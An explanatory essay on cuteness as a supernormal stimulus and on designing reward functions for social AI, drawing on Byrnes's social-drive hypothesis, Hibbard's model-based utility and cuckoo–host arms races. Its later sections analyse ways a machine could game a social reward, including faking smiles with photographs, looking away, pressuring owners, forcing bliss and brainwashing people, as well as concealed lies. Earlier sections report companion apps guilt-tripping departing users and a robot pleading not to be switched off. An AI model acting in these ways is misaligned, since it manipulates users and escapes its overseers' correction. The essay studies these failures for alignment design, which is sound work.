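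The weaker trend is more believable, but it may still be overstated. Collectors and museums keep the bears they like, so the surviving old bears are not a fair sample of those that existed. The heads may also have been about as round as people wanted from the beginning. Facial proportions are only part of a bear's appeal. The University of Montpellier's *What Your Teddy Bear Reveals About You and Your Relationship with Nature* describes a study in which over 11,000 people rated photographs of 436 bears. Comfort contributed most to adults' judgments of a bear's cuteness.

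Adult buyers' choices probably shaped the teddy bear's forehead, with designers supplying the variations. In *The survival of the cutest*, Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995) thought it paradoxical that a toy for infants should evolve to trigger an urge to nurture. Children of six and eight preferred bears with babyish faces, but four-year-olds did not, which suggests that the adults who pay have more influence. In Rorotoko's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett says that dolls changed in a similar way, looking first like people, then like children, and finally like exaggerated children. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements there.

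Cars have no infant form to exaggerate, so a car's cuteness comes entirely from its design. For *Isn’t It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) had a graphic designer alter photographs of 16 car fronts. The designer enlarged the headlights by 20 per cent, shrank the middle grille by 20 per cent, and made the air intake narrower and taller. The researchers also made babyish versions of 16 adult faces, but limited those changes to 10 per cent because larger ones looked unnatural.

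Fifty-seven students took part, and the final analysis included 28 who saw cars and 21 who saw faces. The students rated the altered cars slightly cuter than the originals, at 3.75 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale. Electrodes also recorded a stronger response to the altered cars in the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth, beginning within the first second. Most students showed no visible expression, so a camera would probably have missed the effect.

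The difference did not last. The table gives the average activity of the smiling muscle, in standardised units relative to the moment before each picture appeared.

| Picture | First showing in the cuteness task | Second showing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Babyish cars | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary faces | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Babyish faces | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Miesler and colleagues concluded that the response to baby features does not wear off, because the small changes in response to the babyish pictures were not statistically significant. But the response to the ordinary pictures rose until the babyish ones no longer had an advantage. This matters to a company that pays for cuter headlights, because it wants them to draw a stronger response than ordinary ones.

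Every student had already seen each picture twice in an earlier task, so the "first" showing was really the third. In that earlier task they rated attractiveness, and the babyish features had no effect. The effect appeared when the experimenters asked about cuteness and disappeared one showing later, so the question may have mattered as much as the novelty. The experiment also did not involve buying cars, and a twitch too small to see is weak evidence about what anyone would buy.

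### Robots, AI toys and companion apps

Unlike a teddy bear, whose face is fixed, a robot or an app can respond to the person using it. Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, has white fur and large dark eyes, and it moves and cries when someone strokes it. Lovot, made by the Japanese company Groove X, rolls up to people and raises its arms for a hug, but does no housework. By 2026, language models also allowed toys and companion apps to hold a conversation, remember a child's name, and protest when the conversation ends.

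Some of these machines do people good. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes used the working robot, some used the same robot switched off, and others continued usual care. Residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off one, and showed more pleasure than those receiving usual care. Agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ between the groups, though video recordings suggested some improvement over usual care. These benefits are modest but real, and for someone who enjoys holding the seal, it may not matter much that a machine triggered the instinct to care.

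Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell called cuteness a "dark pattern" in a 2019 paper on home robots, using the designers' term for a feature that steers users against their own interests. They argued that a cute robot encourages people to focus on immediate pleasure instead of the long term, and to hand over emotional data they might otherwise keep private. The paper makes an argument about design and doesn't measure these effects, but the concern is reasonable, because people may be less careful around a robot with a microphone if it has large eyes and seems to need them.

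The clearest experimental evidence concerns displays of distress. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked people to switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot, after doing some tasks with it. For 43 of them, the robot begged to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen left it running, and the rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea, all of whom switched it off. The participants knew that Nao was a machine, but several said they had felt sorry for it.

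Companion apps can make a similar appeal when a user says goodbye. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. The apps answered roughly two in five with a manipulative tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the app would suffer from neglect. In controlled chats, the most effective tactics increased users' activity after saying goodbye more than tenfold. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The same year, the American consumer group PIRG tested AI toys and found that some acted dismayed when the user said it was time to go.

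De Freitas and colleagues had also found that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness about as much as talking to another person does. A company can therefore help its users and still exploit them when they try to leave. An agent rewarded for longer conversations could learn to do this without being told to, and anyone reading its records would see only that people stayed longer.

None of these experiments varied how babyish the machine looked. They are good evidence that people respond to company, touch and pleas from machines, but don't show how much a bigger forehead or a higher voice adds. An experimenter could find out by giving the same software two faces, one more babyish than the other, and comparing how long people use it, what they spend and how they feel a month later.

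### What limits the exploitation

Exaggeration has limits. In the car study's preliminary tests, students accepted a 20 per cent change to a headlight but found the same change to a face unnatural. Borredon and colleagues expect a "sweet spot" beyond which a bear would stop getting cuter. People also judge cuteness by comparison. After looking at very cute infants or puppies, they find the next infant less cute. A shop full of adorable toys may therefore make each new toy seem less cute.

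Knowing that a teddy bear is stuffed doesn't spoil its charm, but it does affect how people treat it. Nobody seeks medical care for one. Similarly, 30 of the 43 people who heard Nao's plea switched it off anyway. People can also resent an emotional appeal once they recognise it. In the farewell experiments, the tactics that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app.

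Costly care should be harder to trigger by mistake than cheap care. Suppose that responding to a real infant is worth 100 units and that p is the probability that the object is one (the numbers are invented). A response that costs c units pays on average when

p > c/100.

A smile that takes 1 unit of effort is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1 per cent, but a sleepless night that takes 60 units is worthwhile only above 60 per cent. A sensible instinct would therefore make people smile readily but lose sleep only when the probability is high. This fits the evidence on toys and cars, which consists mostly of ratings, glances and tiny muscle movements. Adopting a dog is expensive, but a dog does need care.

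Small losses can still add up. An app that keeps someone for an extra five minutes a day uses about 30 hours of their time a year, which few people would agree to give up all at once.

The most important limit is that most people would never neglect a child for a doll, however large its eyes. No ethical experiment could test this directly, but everyday experience supports it. Parents respond to a child's hunger, pain and future as well as its face, and these concerns usually override the appeal of a toy. A machine rewarded only for baby features would treat a teddy bear as a baby and have nothing to correct the mistake.

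Cuteness may still affect how people treat real children. According to research that Kawaguchi and Waller review, mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive ones spent more of their time on routine care. Premature babies whom nurses rated more attractive also thrived better, though healthier babies may simply look more attractive. An early study found that physically abused children had facial proportions that looked older than those of other children their age. These correlations don't prove that a child's face caused the treatment, but they suggest that an instinct to respond to baby features can produce false negatives as well as false positives, with adults giving too little care to a child who needs it but lacks those features.

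## Choosing what the reward should read

A parent can worry about a child at school without seeing or hearing them, but a machine rewarded by a smile detector could not, because its reward stops when the face leaves the camera's view. The designer therefore has to choose the reward function's input, and there are three main options.

1. The raw cue, such as the score from a smile detector.
2. An estimate of what the person in view is feeling, based on their face, voice, words and situation.
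3. The agent's belief about how the person is faring, which it still has when the person is out of sight.

Fooling each option requires a different kind of fake. With the invented rates from the earlier example, an ordinary smile raises the household robot's estimate of the probability that its owner is happy from 0.50 to 0.83. But the robot remembers putting up the photograph of a smiling face, which would show a smile whatever the owner felt. If the robot takes this into account, the photograph leaves its estimate at 0.50.

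| What the reward reads | What a fake has to fool | Score for the photograph | When the owner leaves the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smile itself | The detector | 1 | The reward stops |
| An estimate of the feeling in view | The estimator | 0.83 | The reward stops |
| The robot's belief about the owner | Everything the robot knows, including what it has done | 0.50, the same as without it | The reward continues |

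A good estimator would reject the photograph, but an owner who pretended to be delighted might still fool it. The more of the robot's knowledge the estimator uses, the closer it comes to the third option.

People can still give the robot false beliefs by lying to it, and the robot could deceive itself by arranging for another machine to put up photographs and then erasing its memory of the arrangement. This plan raises the reward if the reward depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, but not if the robot judges the plan by what it believes now, because it can predict that the owner will be no happier and that its later self will be mistaken.

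### Why generalisation has to come before the reward

If the reward is to follow a belief, it has to reach the agent even when no detector is firing. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a big spider, which is bad whether you can see it or only have reason to believe it is nearby. Genes can build a detector only for the visible spider.

If the detector is the only source of punishment, and the brain generalises only afterwards, when it learns which situations to avoid, a hidden spider will seem bad at first because it resembles a visible one. But hidden spiders never set off the detector, so the brain eventually learns that they bring no punishment, and you could then deal with a spider by closing your eyes.

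As an invented example, suppose a visible spider brings a punishment of −10, and the learner at first expects the same from a hidden one. A hidden spider brings no punishment, so each encounter with one moves the expectation a fifth of the way to zero. After ten hidden spiders the expectation is −10 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ −1.1, and after twenty it is about −0.1.

A second learner can come before the reward. It learns which thoughts occur when the detector fires, such as the word "spider" or a certain corner of the basement, and its output can trigger the punishment by itself. If a hidden spider then brings a real punishment of −8, the expectation settles at −8 instead of fading.

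The second learner would fade in the same way if it kept training on hidden spiders. Byrnes proposes that it trains only while you pay attention to what you see, and that at other times it still produces output but does not learn. An engineer would also have to decide when a machine's predictor should keep learning.

A robot that is punished only by the sight of a sad face can avoid the punishment by turning its camera to the wall. To keep caring about the owner, it needs a reward that also responds to the thought of a sad owner.

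### How a brain might read another person's feelings

Byrnes described how brains might do this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a learning part, which includes the cortex. The steering part contains inborn circuits and produces the rewards, but it cannot read the unlabelled concepts that the learning part builds over a lifetime. His hypothesis connects the two parts in five steps.

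1. Inborn detectors respond to rough signs of a *conspecific*, a member of the same species. In people these signs include faces, gait, voices and touch.
2. The detectors turn on a signal in the steering part, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.
3. A learned predictor picks up which thoughts go with the flag and can then turn it on by itself. This extends the flag to people you merely think about.
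4. The flag briefly draws attention away from your own bodily feelings. The cortex's model of those feelings normally has to match your body, but for a fraction of a second it is free to settle on whatever fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about the other person.
5. Another predictor has learned from your own experience to recognise the cortex's pattern for pleasure or displeasure. It responds to the pattern now active, and because the flag is on, the steering part treats the result as the other person's feeling.

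Byrnes illustrates the last two steps with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor has learned from sights and sounds that conversations with Zoe are stressful for you. A second has learned only from your own bodily feelings, not from anything about Zoe. It responds whenever the concept of stress is active, including when Zoe looks stressed. The steering part therefore receives one signal for how the situation feels to you and another for how Zoe seems to feel.

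The steering part doesn't have to understand why Zoe is stressed, because it handles only signals it already uses for its own body. On Byrnes's account, this also means that social instincts can respond directly to what someone seems to feel, but not to what they see or think.

A simplified formula for the resulting reward is

R = c × a × f × g.

Here c is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, and a is how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes links to a brief rise in physiological arousal. The value of f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and g is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If a = 2 and g = −5, a friend's distress (f = 1) gives a reward of −10, while the same distress in an enemy (f = −1) gives +10.

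Byrnes uses *Sympathy Reward* to mean the reward you get when a friend seems to feel good, or the punishment when a friend seems to feel bad. *Approval Reward* is the same thing when the friend is thinking about you. Byrnes believes one circuit produces both. The inborn detectors respond strongly when somebody turns to face you, meets your eye or says hello, and at those moments they are nearly always thinking about you. You therefore learn to want people to feel good about you, as well as to feel good in general.

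This could explain why some people crave admiration but show little compassion. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room but reliably reacts to eye contact will get most of their social reward while other people are thinking about them. Byrnes predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, though he has not checked this.

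### How strong the evidence is

All this is a hypothesis, and Byrnes is less confident in its later parts. He calls the detectors, the flag and the learned predictor "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, but says his account of specific social instincts is much more speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the flag might be, and suggests looking for it by finding an inborn face detector and tracing its output.

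Helpful behaviour is weak evidence for the later steps because simpler rewards could also produce it. In a 2014 experiment that Byrnes cites, rats released trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them. He accepts that this may have nothing to do with reading feelings, since rats might simply find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding, which would be a reward for a raw cue. It would be useful to test whether a rat still opens the trap when it cannot hear or see what happens next.

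The inborn face detector is easier to study. Byrnes thinks it is probably in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) found that neurons there responded faster to three dark blobs on a bright oval than to photographs of faces. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the area contains an innate system for detecting faces.

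The best evidence of a fast face detector comes from *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024). They recorded from 222 neurons in two macaques as the animals viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. The five groups of pictures had similar contrast, size and fineness of detail, so these could not explain a preference for faces. About 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, roughly half the neurons responded differently to different groups, and almost all of these responded most strongly to faces. Areas of the cortex that specialise in faces and objects typically take 80 to 100 milliseconds.

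The researchers then used a drug to silence the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Neurons in the colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. Their preference for faces should have survived if the colliculus detected faces from its direct connection to the eye.

A later experiment ruled out the possibility that the drug had shut the colliculus down. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026) showed that silencing the relay cut visual responses by 98 per cent, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes a second, while bursts linked to eye movements continued. The researchers also silenced part of the primary visual cortex directly, and responses dropped by 95 per cent in a session where the picture fell entirely within the resulting blind patch.

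These results are awkward for Byrnes because he thinks the cortex learns from scratch. If the face detector gets its input through the cortex, it may depend on experience more than he supposes. But the cortex might supply only general information about edges, which an inborn circuit then uses to find faces. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of edge detection in the primary visual cortex, and a classifier using its output could tell faces from other objects about 80 per cent of the time. This shows that edges carry enough information, but the classifier learned from labelled pictures, so it is still unclear whether genes could specify how to use that information.

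Both experiments used adult animals, so neither can show what is inborn. Richard Krauzlis, the senior researcher, believes the circuit may drive the development of the brain's more advanced face recognition, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit*. If so, the circuit would have to work very early in life.

Finding a face is also a much simpler task than reading its expression. When Yu, Katz and Krauzlis began the work in *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, they knew of no direct evidence from neurons that the colliculus processes expressions. Byrnes's hypothesis doesn't require the colliculus to do this, since the inborn detectors only have to register that somebody is there. The anatomy matters less to an engineer, because programs that detect faces and voices already exist and would work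 in a machine regardless of how macaque brains are wired.

### False positives

Byrnes's standard example of a false positive in a social reward is sympathy for a teddy bear. A person who feels sorry for one loses very little, but a powerful machine with the same reward might keep teddy bears comfortable with resources that people could have used.

Photographs of people are a harder case because they show the features that the inborn detectors respond to. Adults today rarely worry about the welfare of a photograph, and Byrnes suspects that this indifference is partly learned. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC. People in Mesopotamia fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues. These rituals have other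 explanations, but if he is right, a machine might also need experience with pictures before it stopped caring about them.

Chatbots can trigger sympathy even though they have no face. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes counts this case as a false positive, which assumes that LaMDA had no feelings. That is probably true, but no accepted test could confirm it. A designer deciding what should trigger a machine's sympathy will face the same uncertainty.

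### False negatives and looking away

*Social drives 1* describes five ways you can fail to sympathize with someone who is suffering. You may not think about them at all, or you may think about them without seeing them as a person, for example because you are looking at a deformity instead of their face. You may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or you may wrongly believe that they are fine. In the formula, the first two make c zero, and the other three change f, a and g.

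Sympathy also gives people a motive to make these mistakes. With the numbers above, a friend's distress lowers your reward by 10 points for as long as you think about it. Helping might end that loss after an hour's work, but thinking about something else ends it immediately. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer deserves it or is actually doing well.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the reason, because it is pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. Anxiety can also force attention back to the problem, and love and a general interest in other people probably help.

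A machine rewarded for an honest belief would have less reason to look away. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its owner is happy, and it can find out for certain by going to look. Its belief will rise to 1 with probability 0.3 and fall to 0 with probability 0.7, so on average it will be

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

exactly what it is already. If the reward equals the belief, the robot cannot expect to gain by staying ignorant.

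Byrnes's circuit lacks this protection because the reward disappears when the flag goes off. A designer could prevent this by computing the reward at every moment for every person the machine knows about, whether or not the machine is thinking about them. The machine could still gain by reasoning dishonestly, and the designer would have to decide which people to include.

### Bliss by force and adulation by brainwashing

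Sympathy Reward can lead a machine to do something terrible even if the machine is right about everyone's feelings. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in a machine that provides pleasant experiences, regardless of what the friend wants. Doctors who performed lobotomies may have felt a similar motivation. A more powerful agent with nothing to restrain it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, which is the same problem as the dopamine drip.

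Sympathy can also go wrong in a more ordinary way, because people tend to assume that others like what they like. An inattentive person may push a friend into situations the friend does not enjoy. A machine with tastes unlike anyone's would need to learn people's preferences from the people themselves.

Approval Reward normally keeps people from forcing happiness on one another, because few of us want to be the person who drugs a friend's drink. But Approval Reward alone could lead to something equally bad. An agent that wanted as much admiration as possible could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than any human can now.

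### What a machine should inherit

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes asks which of these drives to build into a hypothetical future AI that learns the way the human brain does, rather than into today's language models. He expects that without good social drives, this future AI would pursue its reward with no concern for anyone.

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He would leave out their counterparts for enemies, which he calls Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, by fixing f at a positive value. A machine without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But under the hypothesis, the brain recognises other people's feelings using patterns learned from its own feelings, so a machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it. Byrnes thinks the machine may need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, unless engineers find another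 way to label the emotion.

His gut feeling is that the machine should care directly about people but not animals, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He expects people to want this when it requires no sacrifice. That would do little to help farm animals, because treating them better often does require sacrifice.

Byrnes suggests that a machine could acquire sympathy partly by watching videos of people, but would have to interact with live people to learn about approval. Its designers could use a face classifier to choose whose approval would motivate it.

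The notes present the case for and against Approval Reward as an argument between Byrnes's pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist thinks the desire for approval keeps people honest because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent machine could devise lies that nobody would discover, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation only among agents of roughly equal power.

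The optimist replies that Approval Reward also leads people to take pride in their own character. Some people care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash into liking them. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is sure is right. This suggests that he cares about being honest as well as being liked.

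The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, because people who live in isolation or have unchecked power over others often become irrational or behave badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, who in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore, and suggests that engineers might find a setting that makes a machine need less of this contact.

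Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the machine develops them in the right way. Examples of people who were never caught cannot settle this, because even Lee had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments. Fear of being caught is a poor substitute for kindness, since a ruthless machine that feared discovery would wait until it had a better plan.

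A related argument concerns how strong each reward should be. The optimist reasons that very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy does nothing, so somewhere in between there should be a setting that does some good without crushing everything else. The pessimist mostly accepts this, but it depends on what the machine is able to do. Suppose that it chooses the action with the highest value of

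w × pleasure + approval,

where w is the strength of sympathy and the scores are invented.

| What the machine does | Pleasure | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 2 | 10.2 |
| Helps them as they wish | 6 | 10 |
| Forces bliss on them | 100 | 0 |

The machine helps people if w is between 0.05 and about 0.11. If w is lower, it leaves them alone, and if w is higher, it forces bliss on them. If the machine invents a way to produce 1,000 units of pleasure by force, no value of w makes it help. It then leaves people alone if w is below about 0.01 and forces bliss on them if w is above that.

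Limiting how much pleasure counts would restore the range of w in which the machine helps. If pleasure above 10 units added nothing to the score, the machine would help for any w between 0.05 and 2.5. Without a limit, a setting that worked well in the laboratory could fail as soon as the machine became more capable.

In a comment under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says he did not mean to present Approval Reward as definitely a great plan. His current favourite plan is to build a machine that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it, even when they would rather hear something else. He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

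### Computing the reward from a model of the world

Hibbard reached a similar idea through engineering. In a 2012 paper on model-based utility functions, he responded to work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on agents that can tamper with their own observations, as the robot does with its photograph. Hibbard proposed that an agent should work out its *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is, in two steps, rather than by valuing its observations.

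1. Learn a model of the world from everything the agent has observed and done.
2. Calculate utility from the state of the world that the model describes.

Call the agent's history of observations and actions h, the model it has learned q, and each possible history of the world z. In simplified form, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(z),

where P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given the history and the model, U(z) is how good z would be, and the sum covers every possible z. If U counts happy people, the photograph in front of the camera adds nothing. The history h includes the robot's decision to put it there, so a good model gives the owner the same chance of being happy as before.

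The proposal also covers people who are out of sight, because they stay in the model when they are off camera. It has no flag that switches off when the agent thinks about something else. The calculation can include everyone in the model, which removes the main reward for looking away.

Hibbard recognised that the designer cannot write U directly in terms of a model that does not exist yet. The designer has to describe people and happiness in advance, and a program then finds the parts of the learned model that match the description. This assumes that the world contains such things and that the model represents them separately enough to find. Hibbard thought this reasonable for machines that people build to act in the physical world, though he accepted that the method would not work in every conceivable environment.

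Matching is easier to imagine now than it was in 2012, since researchers can find some human concepts inside trained neural networks. Byrnes leans towards a similar method for his own plan. A machine would first learn about emotions by watching people, and programmers would then look for the relevant concepts and label them. But a label can go wrong in the same ways as a detector. If the program matched "person" to a concept that also included realistic dolls, the machine could increase its utility by making dolls, even with a perfectly accurate model of where the dolls were.

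The model can also change after the designer's label has been matched to one of its concepts. A child's concept of happiness may include little more than smiling and playing, while an adult's includes satisfaction with work that involved years of frustration. A machine whose concepts changed this much would have to transfer the label from the old concept to a new one, and several new concepts might fit the old description equally well.

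An accurate model of people's feelings also doesn't determine what U should reward. If U counts only pleasure, the agent will still prefer the heroin.

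## Making the cue detector harder to fool

Even a reward that depends on a model of the world gets its evidence through detectors of faces, voices and words, so it helps to make those detectors hard to fool. Biologists have studied a similar contest between hosts and brood parasites, birds such as cuckoos that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks.

### How a cuckoo chick gets fed

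A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, then receives as much food as a whole brood would. One explanation was that its large body and bright mouth act as a supernormal stimulus. In 1998 Nick Davies and colleagues tested part of this idea by replacing broods of reed warblers with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed the large chick no more than they would feed one of their own.

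The cuckoo's advantage was its begging calls. A single cuckoo chick makes 5.6 calls a second, compared with about 3.6 for a whole brood of reed warblers and about one for a blackbird or thrush chick. When the researchers played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker next to a blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect.

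A parasitic chick may get more food by sounding like several chicks than by sounding like one very hungry chick. A single chick can use only so much food, so parents gain nothing by responding to more begging from it than their own neediest chick would produce, but four chicks can use far more food than one.

Cuckoo begging calls do not increase feeding in every bird species. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings at 93 nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Male swallows fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than in silence, although the team had expected them to feed more. Females also fed less when the recorded cuckoos came from reed warbler nests. Both parents fed less during those recordings than when the same loudspeaker played swallow chicks, so a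 dislike of the loudspeaker does not explain the drop. A signal that exploits one detector can therefore fail against another, which is a reason to use several detectors that work in different ways.

### Egg signatures

Many hosts inspect their eggs and throw out any that look wrong. The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, has an especially hard task because African cuckoo eggs are nearly perfect copies of its own. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, measured the colours and markings of both species' eggs in Zambia. A statistical classifier using these measurements identified the species correctly only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing.

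Each female drongo lays one type of egg all her life, but the types vary greatly between females, from plain white to blotched reddish-brown. Biologists call each female's pattern a *signature*. So a cuckoo's egg can look exactly like a drongo egg and still not match the others in the nest.

Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with an egg from another drongo, usually choosing a similar one. The drongos rejected 76 of them. No single feature predicted these decisions as well as the overall difference between the eggs,

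d = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of the i-th measure of pattern for the host's egg and the foreign one. A large mismatch on any one measure makes d large, so the cuckoo has to get everything right.

The researchers then used this rule to simulate cuckoos laying in randomly chosen nests, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 per cent of cuckoo eggs. If every egg had the average pattern for its species, the figure would be only 35.9 per cent. These percentages are rough, since the rule explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in the drongos' decisions and the sample included just 28 cuckoo eggs. The defence can also harm the drongo's own brood. In six of the experiments, a drongo threw out one of its own eggs.

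Egg signatures work best when their features combine unpredictably. Three background colours and three spot sizes give nine types of egg if any colour can occur with any size, but only three if colour determines size. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) found that parasitised species tended to have very uniform clutches or unpredictable combinations of features, but not both. This is probably because there is little selection for a second defence once the first stops most parasites.

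A designer could give a smile detector something similar by teaching it how each person's face moves when they are happy, so that a photograph of a stranger would not trigger a reward. But the comparison with drongos is too favourable in two ways. In the species that Caves and colleagues studied, parasites lay their eggs haphazardly instead of looking for a nest that matches, whereas a household robot can study one owner for years. A cuckoo also loses an egg with each failed attempt, while a robot whose fake smile fails loses a minute and can try again. Lund and colleagues estimate that a female African cuckoo laying 20 eggs a year raises only about one chick every four years.

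Some parasites also adapt to their hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment with Horsfield's bronze cuckoo, whose chicks normally sound like the fairy-wrens that raise them. When researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to thornbill nests, the chicks changed their begging calls until they closely resembled those of young thornbills.

### Why hosts that reject eggs may accept chicks

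Some birds that reject a close copy of their own egg will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. *Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) discusses two explanations, both useful to an engineer.

A good early defence makes a later one less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that cuckoos lay in 20 of every 100 nests and the hosts reject 90 per cent of the cuckoo eggs. Only two nests in 100 will then contain a cuckoo chick, so the ability to recognise one could help in only a tenth as many nests. In a machine, a filter that removes most fakes may likewise leave the next filter with few examples to learn from.

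Arnon Lotem gives the other explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). A bird can learn what its eggs look like from its first clutch, because even a parasitised clutch normally contains some of its own. But a cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest, so a first-time parent raising one would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would reject its own chicks from then on.

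A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this mistake is so costly. Suppose a bird breeds three times, has a 20 per cent chance of raising a cuckoo each time, and would otherwise raise four chicks. Rejecting a cuckoo chick saves time worth one chick, since the host's own brood is already dead. If the bird learns from its first brood, the expected benefit over the next two seasons is

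0.8 × 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.32 chicks,

and the expected loss from learning the wrong lesson is

0.2 × 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.28 chicks.

The rate of parasitism affects both figures equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. Learning is beneficial only if rejecting a cuckoo saves more than the value of a whole brood.

Birds that learn to recognize their young can learn from the wrong chick. American coots sometimes lay eggs in one another's nests, and parents use the first chicks to hatch as a standard for judging later ones. In 2010 Shizuka and Lyon arranged for a chick from another nest to hatch first, and the parents then discriminated against their own young.

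Grim doubts that Lotem's model applies widely, because first-year birds of many species already reject foreign eggs and so may not need to learn. But Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, found that inexperienced great reed warblers accepted foreign eggs, while older ones became more discriminating. Some hosts also reject chicks. Australian gerygones, which are small warblers, pick up live bronze-cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throw them out of the nest, though in one study they sometimes threw out their own chicks.

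A detector that learns an owner's normal smile during its first weeks in the house could make the same mistake as the coots. If the robot is already using pressure or trickery to get the owner to smile, the detector will learn those smiles as normal. The designer should therefore record the owner's normal smile before the robot has any influence over the owner.

### Signals that are costly to fake

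Parent birds can rely on begging as a sign of hunger only if hungry chicks beg more than well-fed ones. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals can be reliable because they put the signaller at a disadvantage, an idea now known as the *handicap principle*. Later theorists worked out when this is true.

Suppose a worm is worth 10 units to a hungry chick and 2 to a full one, and begging hard enough to get it costs 5 (invented numbers). The hungry chick gains 5 by begging and the full one would lose 3, so only the hungry chick begs. In general, a signal separates those who have the underlying state from those who don't when

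benefit to those without it < cost of signalling < benefit to those with it.

The effort or risk of signaling can also differ between the two groups, as long as signaling is worthwhile only for those with the underlying state. Making the signal difficult or risky is not enough by itself. If the worm were worth 10 units to both chicks, both would beg and the parent would learn nothing from the begging.

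A cuckoo chick can gain from exaggerated begging when a host's own chick would lose. Suppose extra calling uses 2 units of a chick's energy and brings food worth 6 units to the nest. A cuckoo alone in the nest gets all 6, a net gain of 4, while a host chick sharing equally with three others gets 1.5, a net loss of 0.5. Tian and colleagues point out that begging can also harm a host chick's siblings, while a cuckoo has no relatives in the nest.

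Costly signalling protects a social reward only if the agent itself loses more by faking the signal than it gains. A Duchenne smile may be hard for some people to produce at will, but if a robot pressures its owner into smiling, the owner makes the effort and the robot gets the reward. A photograph of a smile could trigger the reward without even that effort.

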